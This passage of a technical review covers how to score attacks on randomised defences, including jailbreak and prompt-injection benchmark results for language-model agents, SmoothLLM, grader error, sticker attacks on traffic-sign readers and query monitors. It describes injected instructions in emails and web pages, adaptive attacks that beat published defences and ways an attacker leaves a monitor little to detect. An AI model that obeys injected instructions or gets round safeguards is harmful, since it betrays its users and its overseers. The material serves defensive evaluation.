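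The beta-binomial forecasts also overstated safety in nine of the 12 cases. In the worst case, the model forecast that 17.5 per cent of requests would survive 1,000 tries, but the measured figure was 11.4 per cent. The error was only six points, but it overstated the surviving share by about half. The forecasts stayed fairly accurate with fewer requests. Feng and colleagues found that the mean error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40.

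Kazdan and colleagues tested three forecasting methods against records of 10,000 attempts per problem, covering mathematics, programming and harmful requests. A common method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate against the logarithm of the number of tries. Some of its forecasts exceeded 100 per cent, partly because the plotted points all come from the same draws and so are not independent, and partly because a trend over a few tries need not continue over many. An earlier method also used a beta distribution, but fitted it to observed success rates sorted into bins, and it consistently underestimated success over many tries. The beta-binomial fit came closest to the measured results.

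There is also evidence against relying on a single beta distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that such a distribution could not fit data in which some inputs failed on nearly every draw, others failed rarely and many never failed in 100 draws. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) likewise found that success over repeated tries did not follow a fixed power law. Attacked images may well show the same pattern, with many failing almost always and many almost never. A beta distribution can have peaks at both ends, but because it has only two parameters, the images that nearly always fail affect the estimate for those that rarely fail.

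Errors can also make an estimate too cautious. In an artificial test by Kazdan and colleagues, half of the problems had a 30 per cent chance of success per try and the other half were impossible. With evenly distributed draws, the fitted model could not distinguish impossible problems from very hard ones and overestimated success over many tries. If the tries were attacks on a defence, the same error would underestimate the strict score.

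Feng and colleagues tested forecasts of 1,000 tries from 100 draws per input, a factor of ten. Their results are weak support for forecasting a million tries from the ten draws commonly used for purification. Kazdan and colleagues point out that even their 10,000 attempts per problem cannot measure probabilities below about one in 10,000. Their model also excludes attackers who learn from each failure and change the input, because it assumes a fixed p.

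## Scoring language-model safety filters

The question of how to score repeated runs also applies to language models. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers that screen users' inputs or the model's replies. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in content, such as an email or a web page, that the model will read while working for someone else. Red teaming means testing a system with such attacks.

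Chance affects these tests in three ways. A language model usually picks each word at random from a weighted list, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful reply on the next. Attackers also vary their prompts, and each new wording has its own failure probability. The grader, often another language model, can also make mistakes when it classifies replies as harmful or harmless. Tests on images avoid this last problem because the evaluator knows the true label.

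A classifier that screens prompts adds little randomness, since it normally classifies the same text the same way. A classifier that screens replies receives a new text on every run, so its result can vary between runs.

### What an attack success rate counts

Most red-teaming studies report an attack success rate. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, a 2025 paper, describes this as typically the share of attempts that succeed, but notes that the definition varies. There are three main possibilities:

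- Success per attempt is 1 minus the average score.
- Success in any of k attempts is the share of prompts that produce at least one harmful reply in k tries, or 1 minus the strict score with N = k.
- Success by vote is the share of prompts for which most replies are harmful.

A majority vote is rarely a sensible way to count harmful replies, because one set of dangerous instructions can cause harm even if the model refused nine other times. Voting makes more sense inside a defence that combines several replies before answering.

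Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model released with two sets of safeguards. Its system card, a public report by Anthropic (September 2026), uses the first two definitions for different tests. For malicious coding requests, testers ran 61 prompts ten times each, and the model refused in 90.3 per cent of runs. Given that average, the share of prompts refused all ten times could be anywhere from about 36 to 90 per cent. For prompt injection, the card reports the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

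### Success after several attempts

Anthropic has reported prompt-injection results by number of attempts for several models. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, a 4.7 per cent success rate per attempt would have risen to 38 per cent after ten and 99 per cent after 100. The attacks must therefore have succeeded mostly in some scenarios and rarely or never in others.

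Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark was for a time the usual source of such figures. It contains 4,700 attacks from a public competition, covering 44 kinds of behaviour. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported that most of the 19 models tested broke policy on nearly all of the behaviours within 10 to 100 queries. Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) that it had retired ART because its models scored at or near the maximum, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them.

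Its replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several developers. The September card gives results for up to 15 attempts instead of 100:

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
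| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The most robust model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2 per cent after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24 and 53 per cent.

The figures for Fable 5.1 rest on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or 0.07 per cent, according to Anthropic's counts. If the runs were independent, a 95 per cent interval for the success rate per attempt would be about 0.02 to 0.16 per cent. Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 is probably real, but its true attack success rate could easily be twice the reported rate or less than half of it.

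The benchmark also changed. The attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0 per cent in July, on 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and 4.8 per cent in September, on 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The September test also ran with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, though Anthropic found that this did not make attacks more successful. The July figure for Opus 5 and the September figures for other models therefore come from different tests.

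These rates also depend on how the benchmark's makers chose the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes sampling up to nine successful competition attacks for each combination of model and behaviour. For the version in the system cards, Gray Swan then chose attacks that worked on several models. The resulting rates measure how well a model resists attacks that worked elsewhere, and are a poor guide to how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Models that took part in the competition tend to do worse because competitors tailored attacks to them, so Anthropic now leaves such models out of its comparison.

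Developers report prompt-injection results in different formats. A June 2026 VentureBeat comparison found that Anthropic reported attack success over increasing numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks. Google published no prompt-injection figure for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta used a benchmark of 97 tasks without reporting repeated attempts. A single score from one developer can't be ranked against a 15-attempt rate from another, even if both are called attack success rates.

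### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by learning from its interactions with a model. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic reports the share of all attempts that succeed (the average rule) and the number of scenarios with at least one success (the strict rule).

The two can disagree about whether a safeguard helps. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) includes a test on 14 scenarios in which the model operates a computer through its screen. These are the results when the models reasoned in writing before acting, which Anthropic calls thinking:

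| Model | Attempts, no safeguards | Attempts, safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Scenarios, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 6.21% | 6 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

Safeguards nearly halved the success rate per attempt for Sonnet 4.6, yet the attacker succeeded in three more scenarios. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic traced the increase to one scenario that went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. With 14 scenarios, that single success raises the strict rate by 7.1 percentage points but the rate per attempt by less than 0.04 points. Neither increase is good evidence that safeguards made a model easier to attack, but the table shows how unstable an any-of-200 figure is with so few scenarios.

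Whether Opus 4.8 ranks better with or without thinking also depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Without safeguards, it lost a larger share of attempts with thinking (7.14 per cent) than without it (6.21 per cent), but fewer scenarios (seven compared with nine).

The type of attack can matter far more than the number of attempts. In the September card, the fixed attacks of the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.3 per cent of coding tests after 15 attempts. Shade, which Gray Swan had trained on its 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, succeeded in 31 of them. Extra attempts explain only a small part of this gap, because 9.26 per cent of Shade's individual attempts succeeded. With probes that look for injected instructions, Shade succeeded in 18 scenarios and 2.05 per cent of attempts.

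Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive because real attackers rarely know the exact setting in advance and risk detection with each attempt. The argument is fair for the 200 attempts but weaker for the training, because a determined attacker may be able to practise on a similar set-up.

Attempts may also affect one another. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. He received more than 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. At first the assistant processed them in batches, and obvious attacks early in a batch made it treat all the later emails as suspicious. He then gave each email a fresh context.

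If the 6,000 emails had been independent attempts with the same chance of success, the lack of any successes would put that chance below about 0.05 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. But the emails were batched, so they were not independent, and the 2,000 strangers who sent them varied in skill, so the chance of success varied too. The result also doesn't carry over to other tasks. VentureBeat reported that in Anthropic's tests of the same model, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6 per cent of scenarios on a graphical interface without safeguards, but never succeeded in a coding environment.

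### A score for the most effective attacks

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) uses a scoring rule that falls between average and strict. It reports results on StrongReject, an academic benchmark that combines harmful requests with many published jailbreak techniques. The score, goodness@0.1, is the model's safety against the most effective tenth of techniques, selected "per prompt", so different techniques may count for each request.

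Suppose that there are 40 techniques and that two of them work on a certain request. The average score for that request is 95 per cent and the strict score is zero. The most effective tenth consists of four techniques, two of which work, so goodness@0.1 is 50 per cent. In general, if a share w of techniques works on a request, and each either works or fails, the score is

max( 0, 1 − w/0.1 )

With ten techniques, the most effective tenth is a single technique, so this is the strict rule. If the evaluator counted all the techniques, the result would be the average.

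This makes goodness@0.1 less sensitive than the strict rule to a single odd result and harder to inflate than the average. Adding useless techniques to the benchmark still raises the score, because the tenth that counts then includes more techniques. The score is also the same whether a tenth of the techniques work on a request or all of them do.

Because replies are random, scoring techniques on the same replies used to select them can also make a filter look less safe than it is. Suppose each of the 40 techniques has a 5 per cent chance of producing a harmful reply, and the evaluator tries each once. Choosing the four most successful and scoring them on those replies gives an expected goodness@0.1 of about 52 per cent, but new replies to the same four would be safe 95 per cent of the time. The final score therefore needs fresh samples, as it does with attacked images.

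The goodness@0.1 measure seems to be falling out of use. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* still includes StrongReject but doesn't mention it, and describes the result as the rate of outputs that are "not unsafe". But a copy of OpenAI's *evaluations hub* saved in February 2026 still had the old definition.

### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (2023) applies the idea behind randomised smoothing to text. It targets jailbreaks that attach a carefully chosen string of characters, called an adversarial suffix, to a harmful request:

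1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change q per cent of the characters in each.
2. Send every copy to the language model.
3. Have a judge mark each reply as jailbroken or not.
4. If the share of jailbroken replies exceeds a threshold γ, the vote is "jailbroken". Otherwise it is "safe".
5. Return one of the replies that agree with the vote.

The changed characters replace Gaussian noise, and the model and judge together act as the base classifier. There are only two labels, so setting γ to one half gives a simple majority vote.

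Under step 5, the system returns a harmful reply when its judge labels most of the replies harmful, although refusing would be safer. Even a correct "safe" vote doesn't guarantee a safe reply. If three of ten replies are harmful and the judge labels one of those three safe, the vote is "safe" by eight to two. The user then has a one in eight chance of receiving the harmful reply that was labelled safe.

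The defence comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it rests on an assumption about the attack. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) restates it: a suffix is k-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever at least k of the suffix's characters change. (This k has nothing to do with the number of attempts.)

Suppose a 200-character prompt has a 100-character suffix, and the defence changes 20 characters chosen at random in each copy. On average, ten of them fall in the suffix. If changing five suffix characters is enough to defeat the jailbreak (k = 5), it will fail in more than 99 per cent of copies. If k is 10, the guarantee covers only about 59 per cent of copies, and a majority vote among 11 could still go wrong about a quarter of the time. For larger k, the guarantee may cover fewer than half of the copies. Randomised smoothing does not need an assumption about k, because its guarantee covers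 every change within the radius. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* proposes a probabilistic certificate that does not require the jailbreak to fail every time.

The assumption also holds only for attacks that depend on exact characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) found that changing characters in the prompt works well against these attacks but protects only moderately against jailbreaks written in ordinary language, and makes the model worse at normal tasks. It proposes changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

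*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) later reported that stronger adaptive attacks got past published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which is reason for caution about defences of this general kind. An evaluator testing a vote over copies therefore needs an adaptive attack, and should score the system's final reply because individual copies never reach the user.

### When success rates can be compared

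Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare (conceptual coherence), and the tests must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). Collecting more data can't fix a comparison that fails either condition.

Their main example of the first problem is a paper that reported success rates of 89 per cent for its own attack and 31 per cent for an older one. The new attack counted as successful on a prompt if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the older one got only one reply per prompt. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of 392 will be. The new attack may still be better, but these two figures aren't enough to tell.

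Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment on two older models, using 49 replies per prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. The average chance of success with one reply stayed at about 20 per cent under most settings, but success in any of 49 replies rose clearly under settings that made replies more varied. This happened because many prompts moved from almost no chance of success per reply to a small one, which adds up over 49 replies.

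They also found that repeating unaltered harmful prompts up to 50 times succeeded for 83 per cent of the prompts on one older model. Another study had reported 88 per cent for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on that model, also counting any success in about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point gap means little. But the repetition result supports the first study's recommendation that a new attack scored over k attempts should have to beat k plain repetitions of the original request.

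The name "Top-1" can mislead, because some papers use it for the share of prompts on which at least one of several jailbreaks works, and others use it for the success rate of the best single jailbreak. Goodfellow pointed out the same difference for attacks on image classifiers.

A safety test can mislead if its prompts ask for things the policy allows. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study which reported that jailbreaks were especially successful at getting models to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They read the ten prompts in that category and judged that a compliant answer would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two. Answering a permitted question isn't a safety failure, so a high success rate on these prompts is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

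*The Attacker Moves Second* used different success criteria for human and automated attacks. In its human competition, an attack counted only if the model completed both the attacker's task and the user's. Its automated attacks had to complete only the attacker's task. An attack that achieved the attacker's task but not the user's would therefore count as a success only if it was automated.

### Grader error

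A grader can miss a harmful reply or raise a false alarm over a harmless one. Suppose that a share p of replies is really harmful, that the grader catches a share T of these, and that it wrongly flags a share F of harmless replies. As Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected success rate per attempt is then

T·p + F·(1 − p)

In their example, two models both give harmful replies half of the time, and the grader is right on 80 per cent of replies from each. The reported success rate is nevertheless 60 per cent for one model and 46 per cent for the other. This happens if the grader has T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 on the first model, and T = 0.76 and F = 0.16 on the second. Evaluators therefore need both error rates for each model they compare, not only the grader's overall accuracy.

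Changing the grader can also reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which an attack's success rate under a rule-based grader was 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a language model graded the attack instead, the rates were 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet.

False alarms do much more damage under a strict count. If a model never gives a harmful reply and the grader's errors are independent, the chance of wrongly recording at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − F)^k:

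| False-alarm rate F | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 18.3% | 86.7% | 98.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% | 63.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 18.1% |

A grader that wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless replies would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on 87 per cent of prompts over 100 attempts, but would raise the success rate per attempt by only two percentage points. Grading errors can also distort very low success rates. A false-alarm rate of 0.07 per cent would be enough to produce all five recorded successes against Fable 5.1.

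Grading errors that are independent across attempts are the worst case for the strict count. If the grader always misreads the replies to 2 per cent of prompts and grades the rest correctly, the strict count is wrong on only 2 per cent of prompts, however many attempts there are. Real errors probably fall between these extremes, because some topics and styles of reply are harder to grade than others.

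Missed successes, by contrast, affect the measured success rate per attempt more than the chance of detecting at least one success in many attempts. A grader that detects 80 per cent of harmful replies understates the success rate per attempt by a fifth. But if 10 per cent of replies to a prompt are harmful, the grader will still almost certainly detect at least one in 100 attempts.

An evaluator can reduce false alarms by having several graders vote on each reply. With three graders, each wrongly flagging 2 per cent of harmless replies independently, a majority wrongly flags about 0.12 per cent. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one false success falls from 87 to 11 per cent. But graders built on similar models will often make the same mistakes. If half of each grader's false alarms come from replies that mislead all three, the chance is still at least 63 per cent. Running one grader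 three times has the same weakness, since it removes only the errors that vary from run to run.

A vote among graders corrects errors in judging individual replies, whereas a vote over attempts changes what the evaluator is measuring. Suppose a model gives three harmful replies in 100 attempts. If graders vote on each reply and get them all right, they confirm three successful attacks, and the prompt counts as lost under the strict rule. A majority vote over the 100 attempts would count the same prompt as safe, by 97 to three.

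Under a strict count, people can also check the flagged replies by hand. With a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, a safe model will produce about two flagged replies in 100 attempts at each prompt, so people need not read all 100. When an attack is meant to make a model take an action, a program can often check directly whether the action happened. Anthropic does this in its tests of models that use a web browser.

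## Choosing a score for a given attacker and system

A scoring rule suits a defence if it counts what an attacker could gain from the deployed system. Before running any attack, an evaluator can usually choose the rule by asking the following six questions in order.

1. **What does the system do before it answers?** One try is one complete decision by the deployed system, whether that takes a single draw, a vote over 101 draws or three seconds of video. The evaluator should count those decisions and not the draws inside them.
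2. **How many successes does the attacker need?** If one is enough, the strict rule applies. If every success does about the same harm, the average score measures the total. An attacker who needs three successes in ten tries calls for a threshold of three.
3. **How many tries can the attacker make before the system blocks them?** This number is M, and it should include tries from every account and device the attacker can use.
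4. **What does a failed try cost?** The cost may be money, time or the risk of getting caught, and it can stop an attacker sooner than a lock does.
5. **Does the attacker see the result?** An attacker who does can stop at the first success and use the failures to improve the input. One who does not has to prepare the input elsewhere, so the evaluator should test only finished inputs.
6. **Are the tries independent?** If the system stores its answers or always uses the same noise, a second try only repeats the first.

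The score should use a majority vote if the system itself does. If the system makes its decisions separately, there is little reason to score them by majority vote unless the attacker has to succeed on more than half of them, as with a fleet of devices.

When nothing else limits the number of tries M, an evaluator can use the cost of each try instead. If a try costs the attacker c and a success is worth V, trying again is profitable only while p, the probability that the defence fails on a try, is above c/V. The useful score is then the share of inputs with p below that threshold. With a cost of one cent and a gain of five dollars, the threshold is 0.002. This avoids the problem that almost every randomised defence scores zero against unlimited tries, but the evaluator needs about 1,500 draws without a failure on a single image to be 95 per cent confident that its p is below 0.002.

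### Four cases

| System | One try | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Login check that locks after ten failures | One login decision | Strict, over ten decisions |
| Spam or abuse filter with free retries | One filtered message | Strict, as a curve over the number of tries |
| Content screen where each failure does limited harm | One screened item | Average |
| Traffic-sign reader that combines video frames | One complete approach to a sign | Average over complete approaches |

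The login check is the easiest case, because one success is enough and the lock fixes M. Kassis and colleagues explain that ten draws is the usual choice because a login system would block the attacker at that point. But an attacker may get more than ten tries. Suppose an impostor's altered photograph has p = 0.01. Ten tries have about a 10 per cent chance of producing a success. If the count of failures resets when the real owner logs in each day, the impostor can make nine tries a day, or 270 in a month. The right M is then 270, and the chance of success is 93 per cent. The attacker's chances also rise with the number of accounts. If each account has a 99 per cent chance of surviving ten tries, an attacker who will accept any one of 500 accounts will almost certainly get into at least one.

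If attackers can retry against a spam or abuse filter without penalty, there is no natural M, so a single strict score would depend on an arbitrary choice. A curve of survival against the number of tries lets each reader pick the point that matches the attacker they worry about. The curve suits an attacker who needs only one success, such as getting one message to one person or one banned picture onto a site. For bulk mail, the average score is the better measure of the nuisance, because a spammer who sends the same message to a million people gets a million draws, and the share that arrives is p.

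The average score suits the content screen because harm is proportional to the share of attacked items that get through. If 10,000 attacked items arrive in a day and the average score is 95 per cent, about 500 get through, whether the failures fall on a few items or are spread over all of them. A strict score over ten draws could be as low as 60 per cent for the same screen, which would greatly exaggerate the harm. The average should be weighted towards the kinds of item that arrive most often. It is no longer suitable if one failure leads to many more, for instance if other users copy a banned video once it is up.

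The traffic-sign reader needs more care, because the usual tests score individual frames and the car acts on all of them together.

### From video frames to the whole vehicle

A car's camera captures the same sign in dozens of frames on one approach. Researchers who put stickers on signs have mostly reported the share of frames in which the attack works, which is the average score with frames as draws. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether that figure predicts what the car does in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*. They filmed altered stop signs from 45 metres down to 4 and measured how often four object detectors found the sign in each stretch of road. They then fed those rates into a driving simulator with tracking, planning and control software.

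The best attack hid the sign in 71.2 per cent of frames, but neither it nor any of the four others made the simulated car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. The tracking software always registered the sign while the car could still brake in time. Wang, Luo and colleagues attribute this to the design of the attacks, which were optimised on sign sizes that do not match a real approach and did not account for how a car brakes. Their own attack corrects both faults and raised the rate of violations by "around 70%", which presumably means percentage points, since the earlier attacks caused no violations.

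The simulator may have underestimated how often the car would miss the sign. It dropped each detection at random at the measured rate, which treats the frames as independent. An attack that hides the sign in 71.2 per cent of frames would hide it in all of ten independent frames only about 3 per cent of the time. But frames from one approach share the same light and much the same angle. If the frames in each approach all failed or all succeeded together, the car would miss the sign on 71.2 per cent of approaches.

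In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) studied this question in cars on sale in the United States. They showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models they tested still reacted to the sign. Once such a car detects a sign, it keeps the result until it passes the sign's position.

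This memory has opposite effects on two kinds of attack. A hiding attack has to work all the way along the approach, while an appearing attack, which makes the car see a sign that is not there, has to work only once. Divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to register a sign, and let fⱼ be the attack's success rate in stretch j. If the stretches are independent, the chances of success are

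Hiding: f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

Appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_m)

The first formula applies to a hiding attack, which must succeed in every stretch of road because the car gets another chance to detect the object in each one. The second applies to an appearing attack, which needs to succeed in only one stretch, and is the resubmission formula with stretches in place of tries. With five stretches and a 50 per cent success rate in each, a hiding attack succeeds 3 per cent of the time and an appearing attack 97 per cent, although a frame-by-frame score would rate them as equal.

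Wang, Xie and colleagues applied the formula for hiding to three published sticker attacks on stop signs, with full knowledge of the detector:

| Attack | Average over distances | Estimate for the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ hid the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, so the car had an easy chance to see it. Scoring the whole approach instead of averaging over frames can also change how attacks rank. The hiding version of SIB has a higher average over frames than the appearing version, but over a whole approach the hiding version succeeds an estimated 45.1 per cent of the time and the appearing version 87.6 per cent.

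The estimates average over three driving speeds and over memory times from 0.05 to 1 second, because nobody outside the manufacturers knows how long a real car needs. They also assume that stretches fail independently, so they are rough.

On the real cars, Wang, Xie and colleagues tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, including two versions of each attack prepared on different detectors, and ran each combination three times. Two combinations worked every time and 28 never did. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent on unfamiliar detectors in the original papers. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that a major reason for the drop may be that cars keep signs in memory. Their results give this only limited support, because the one car that did not keep signs in memory resisted every attack and both successes were against a car that did. The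 attackers' lack of access to the cars' software probably mattered more.

The same results are strong evidence that repeated runs of a combination were not independent. All six successful runs fell in two combinations, which would have a chance of less than one in a million if the six had been scattered at random over the 90 runs. Repeating a run with the same sign and car gave the testers almost no new information, at least in the same car park and the same sunny weather. However, three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37 per cent, so they do not show that these attacks are 100 per cent reliable.

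*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had earlier found the same consistency. The signs that fooled a commercial sign reader did so on almost every lap of a test track. Combining many frames does not protect a car from an attack that works on all of them. The study counted a sign that the car ignored as a failed attack, and a sign that froze the reader for about a minute as a successful one. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign would also count the ignored sign as a success.

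The evaluator of a sign reader should treat each complete approach to the sign as one draw and report the share of approaches on which the car responds correctly, separately for hiding and appearing attacks. The approaches should vary in speed, weather and car model. If the attacker wants a single accident, M is in principle the number of cars that pass the sign. But cars of the same model seem to respond alike, so the number of different models on the road may matter more than traffic volume.

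### Retry limits and repeated queries

Strict scoring can be too pessimistic if it allows more tries than the real system does, so M should be set at the system's real limit, as Wang and colleagues also advise in *DiffHammer*. The choice of M can change the score a great deal. Under their strongest attack at 8/255, DiffPure's score for one try was nearly twice its score for ten. Yet even with one try, the attack succeeded on more than half of the images, so limiting retries is not enough to protect a system whose defence usually fails on the first try.

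A limit also works only if the system recognises that the tries belong together. Some systems do this by count and others by looking for suspicious patterns in the queries. Suppose that after each failed try the system catches and blocks the attacker with probability d. The chance that the attacker ever succeeds is then

p / ( p + (1 − p) · d )

Suppose an attacker keeps submitting an image that succeeds with probability p = 0.1 on each try, and a monitor blocks the attacker after each failed try with probability d. The attacker eventually succeeds 92 per cent of the time if d is 0.01, 53 per cent if d is 0.1 and 18 per cent if d is 0.5. A limit of one try would reduce this to 10 per cent, so a monitor has to catch repeated tries quickly to be nearly as effective.

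There is little evidence on how well such monitoring works. Rashid and Such note, citing earlier research, that analysing queries for abnormal patterns can expose an attacker. Some of the moving target defences for malware detection also replace their models when a user reaches a query budget. But the attackers in Rashid and Such's study achieved high rates of evasion with substitute models trained on the detector's answers to 100 programs or fewer. Attackers who already had the detector's training data needed no queries to prepare their programs. Rashid and Such kept the number of queries low because fewer queries attract less notice, but they did not report testing a monitor against these attacks. Their results therefore show only that a capable attacker may leave a monitor little to detect.

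The same holds for a white-box attacker on images, who can do all the preparation on a private copy of the system, leaving only the resubmissions for a monitor to detect. A system can easily recognise an exact copy of an earlier image and, with more effort, a near copy. The looser the match, the more honest users it will block for sending a similar picture twice. An evaluator who wants a monitor to count towards the defence's score should test it against attackers who know about it, and also publish the survival curve with the monitor switched off.

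The opposite complaint is that majority scoring is too lenient because an attacker needs only one success. This is true of a system that answers after a single draw. If the system takes a majority vote over several draws, the attacker needs one wrong majority answer, and a majority-vote score on its own accounts for only one try. Applying the strict rule to whole votes fixes this by counting the defence as broken if any majority answer is wrong.

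### RobustBench leaves randomised defences out

The best-known leaderboard, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), avoids the choice of scoring rule. To enter, a model must have gradients that are not generally zero, give the same output whenever it receives the same input, and not run an optimisation loop before answering.

They exclude randomness partly because attacks on it are hard to standardise. EOT is often effective but not always sufficient, and noise makes attackers' estimates vary from run to run, which weakens standard attacks whether or not they use gradients. They add that a randomised model may change its decision between runs, so "even the definition of robust accuracy differs" from that of a deterministic one. They accept that randomness can improve robustness and say they will lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test appears.

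In May 2026, Croce and colleagues still listed all three conditions on the project's software page. They write that defences that break them often only make gradient-based attacks harder, unless they have provable guarantees, as randomised smoothing does. DiffPure and GDMP both fail the condition on randomness. The deterministic purifier of Hoang and colleagues would meet that condition, but the ban on optimisation loops would probably exclude it because it searches for a better image before classifying.

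This is a sensible policy for a leaderboard that has to test more than a hundred models in the same way. Stating the rule and the number of draws would solve the problem of definition. The attacks are a bigger obstacle. DiffPure's single-draw score fell by more than 20 points when researchers improved the attack without changing the rule, and a leaderboard that had published the earlier score would have misled its readers for years.

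The exclusion also hides a comparison a buyer would want. The top CIFAR-10 entry on the software page has a clean accuracy of 93.68 per cent and a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent at 8/255. Because the model is deterministic, the robust figure is the same for one try or a thousand, though a stronger attack could still lower it. A figure for DiffPure is hard to interpret without knowing the number of tries.

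### What an evaluation should report

No single number serves all four of the systems above, but an evaluation can publish enough for readers to work out the one they need. Six items would do it:

- **The deployed rule.** This means the number of draws behind each decision, how the system combines them, and what it does when they tie or when it abstains.
- **Failure counts for every input.** For each image, the evaluator gives the number of wrong results out of N fresh draws. With more than two classes, readers need the labels as well.
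- **A curve of survival against tries.** It should run from one try to N, with the limit of the real system marked on it.
- **A clean baseline under the same rule.** Unattacked images should go through the same number of draws and the same scoring.
- **An attack fitted to the score.** The report should state what the attack maximised, when it stopped and which image it kept.
- **The number of inputs.** An interval for the score should go with it.

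Most of this takes no extra computing, since the evaluator has already made the draws. Here is how a reader could use the counts. Suppose an evaluator attacks 100 images, makes ten fresh draws on each finished image and publishes this table:

| Wrong draws out of ten | Images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 |

The strict score over ten draws is 30 per cent, the share of images in the first row. With two classes, the majority-vote score is 70 per cent, the share of images with fewer than five wrong draws. The average score is 64 per cent, because 360 of the 1,000 draws are wrong.

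Readers can also use the table to answer questions the evaluator didn't ask. For a system that blocks the attacker after three tries, they can calculate the share of all possible sets of three draws that contain no failure for each row. An image with one wrong draw survives in 84 of the 120 possible sets, and one with two wrong draws survives in 56. Adding up the rows gives a survival rate of 50.4 per cent, and the same method gives 42.5 per cent for five tries. A system that votes over three draws would get 66.9 per cent of the images right.

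Published totals do not allow this. The strict and majority-vote scores that Kassis and colleagues reported for DiffPure, 17.19 and 39.45 per cent, correspond to 44 and 101 of their 256 images, but they do not show how many images would survive three tries. How useful the counts are also depends on the attack that produced them. If the attack in the example had stopped as soon as one draw went wrong, a longer attack might have pushed the 40 images with one, two or four wrong draws past five, in which case the 70 per cent would be too high.
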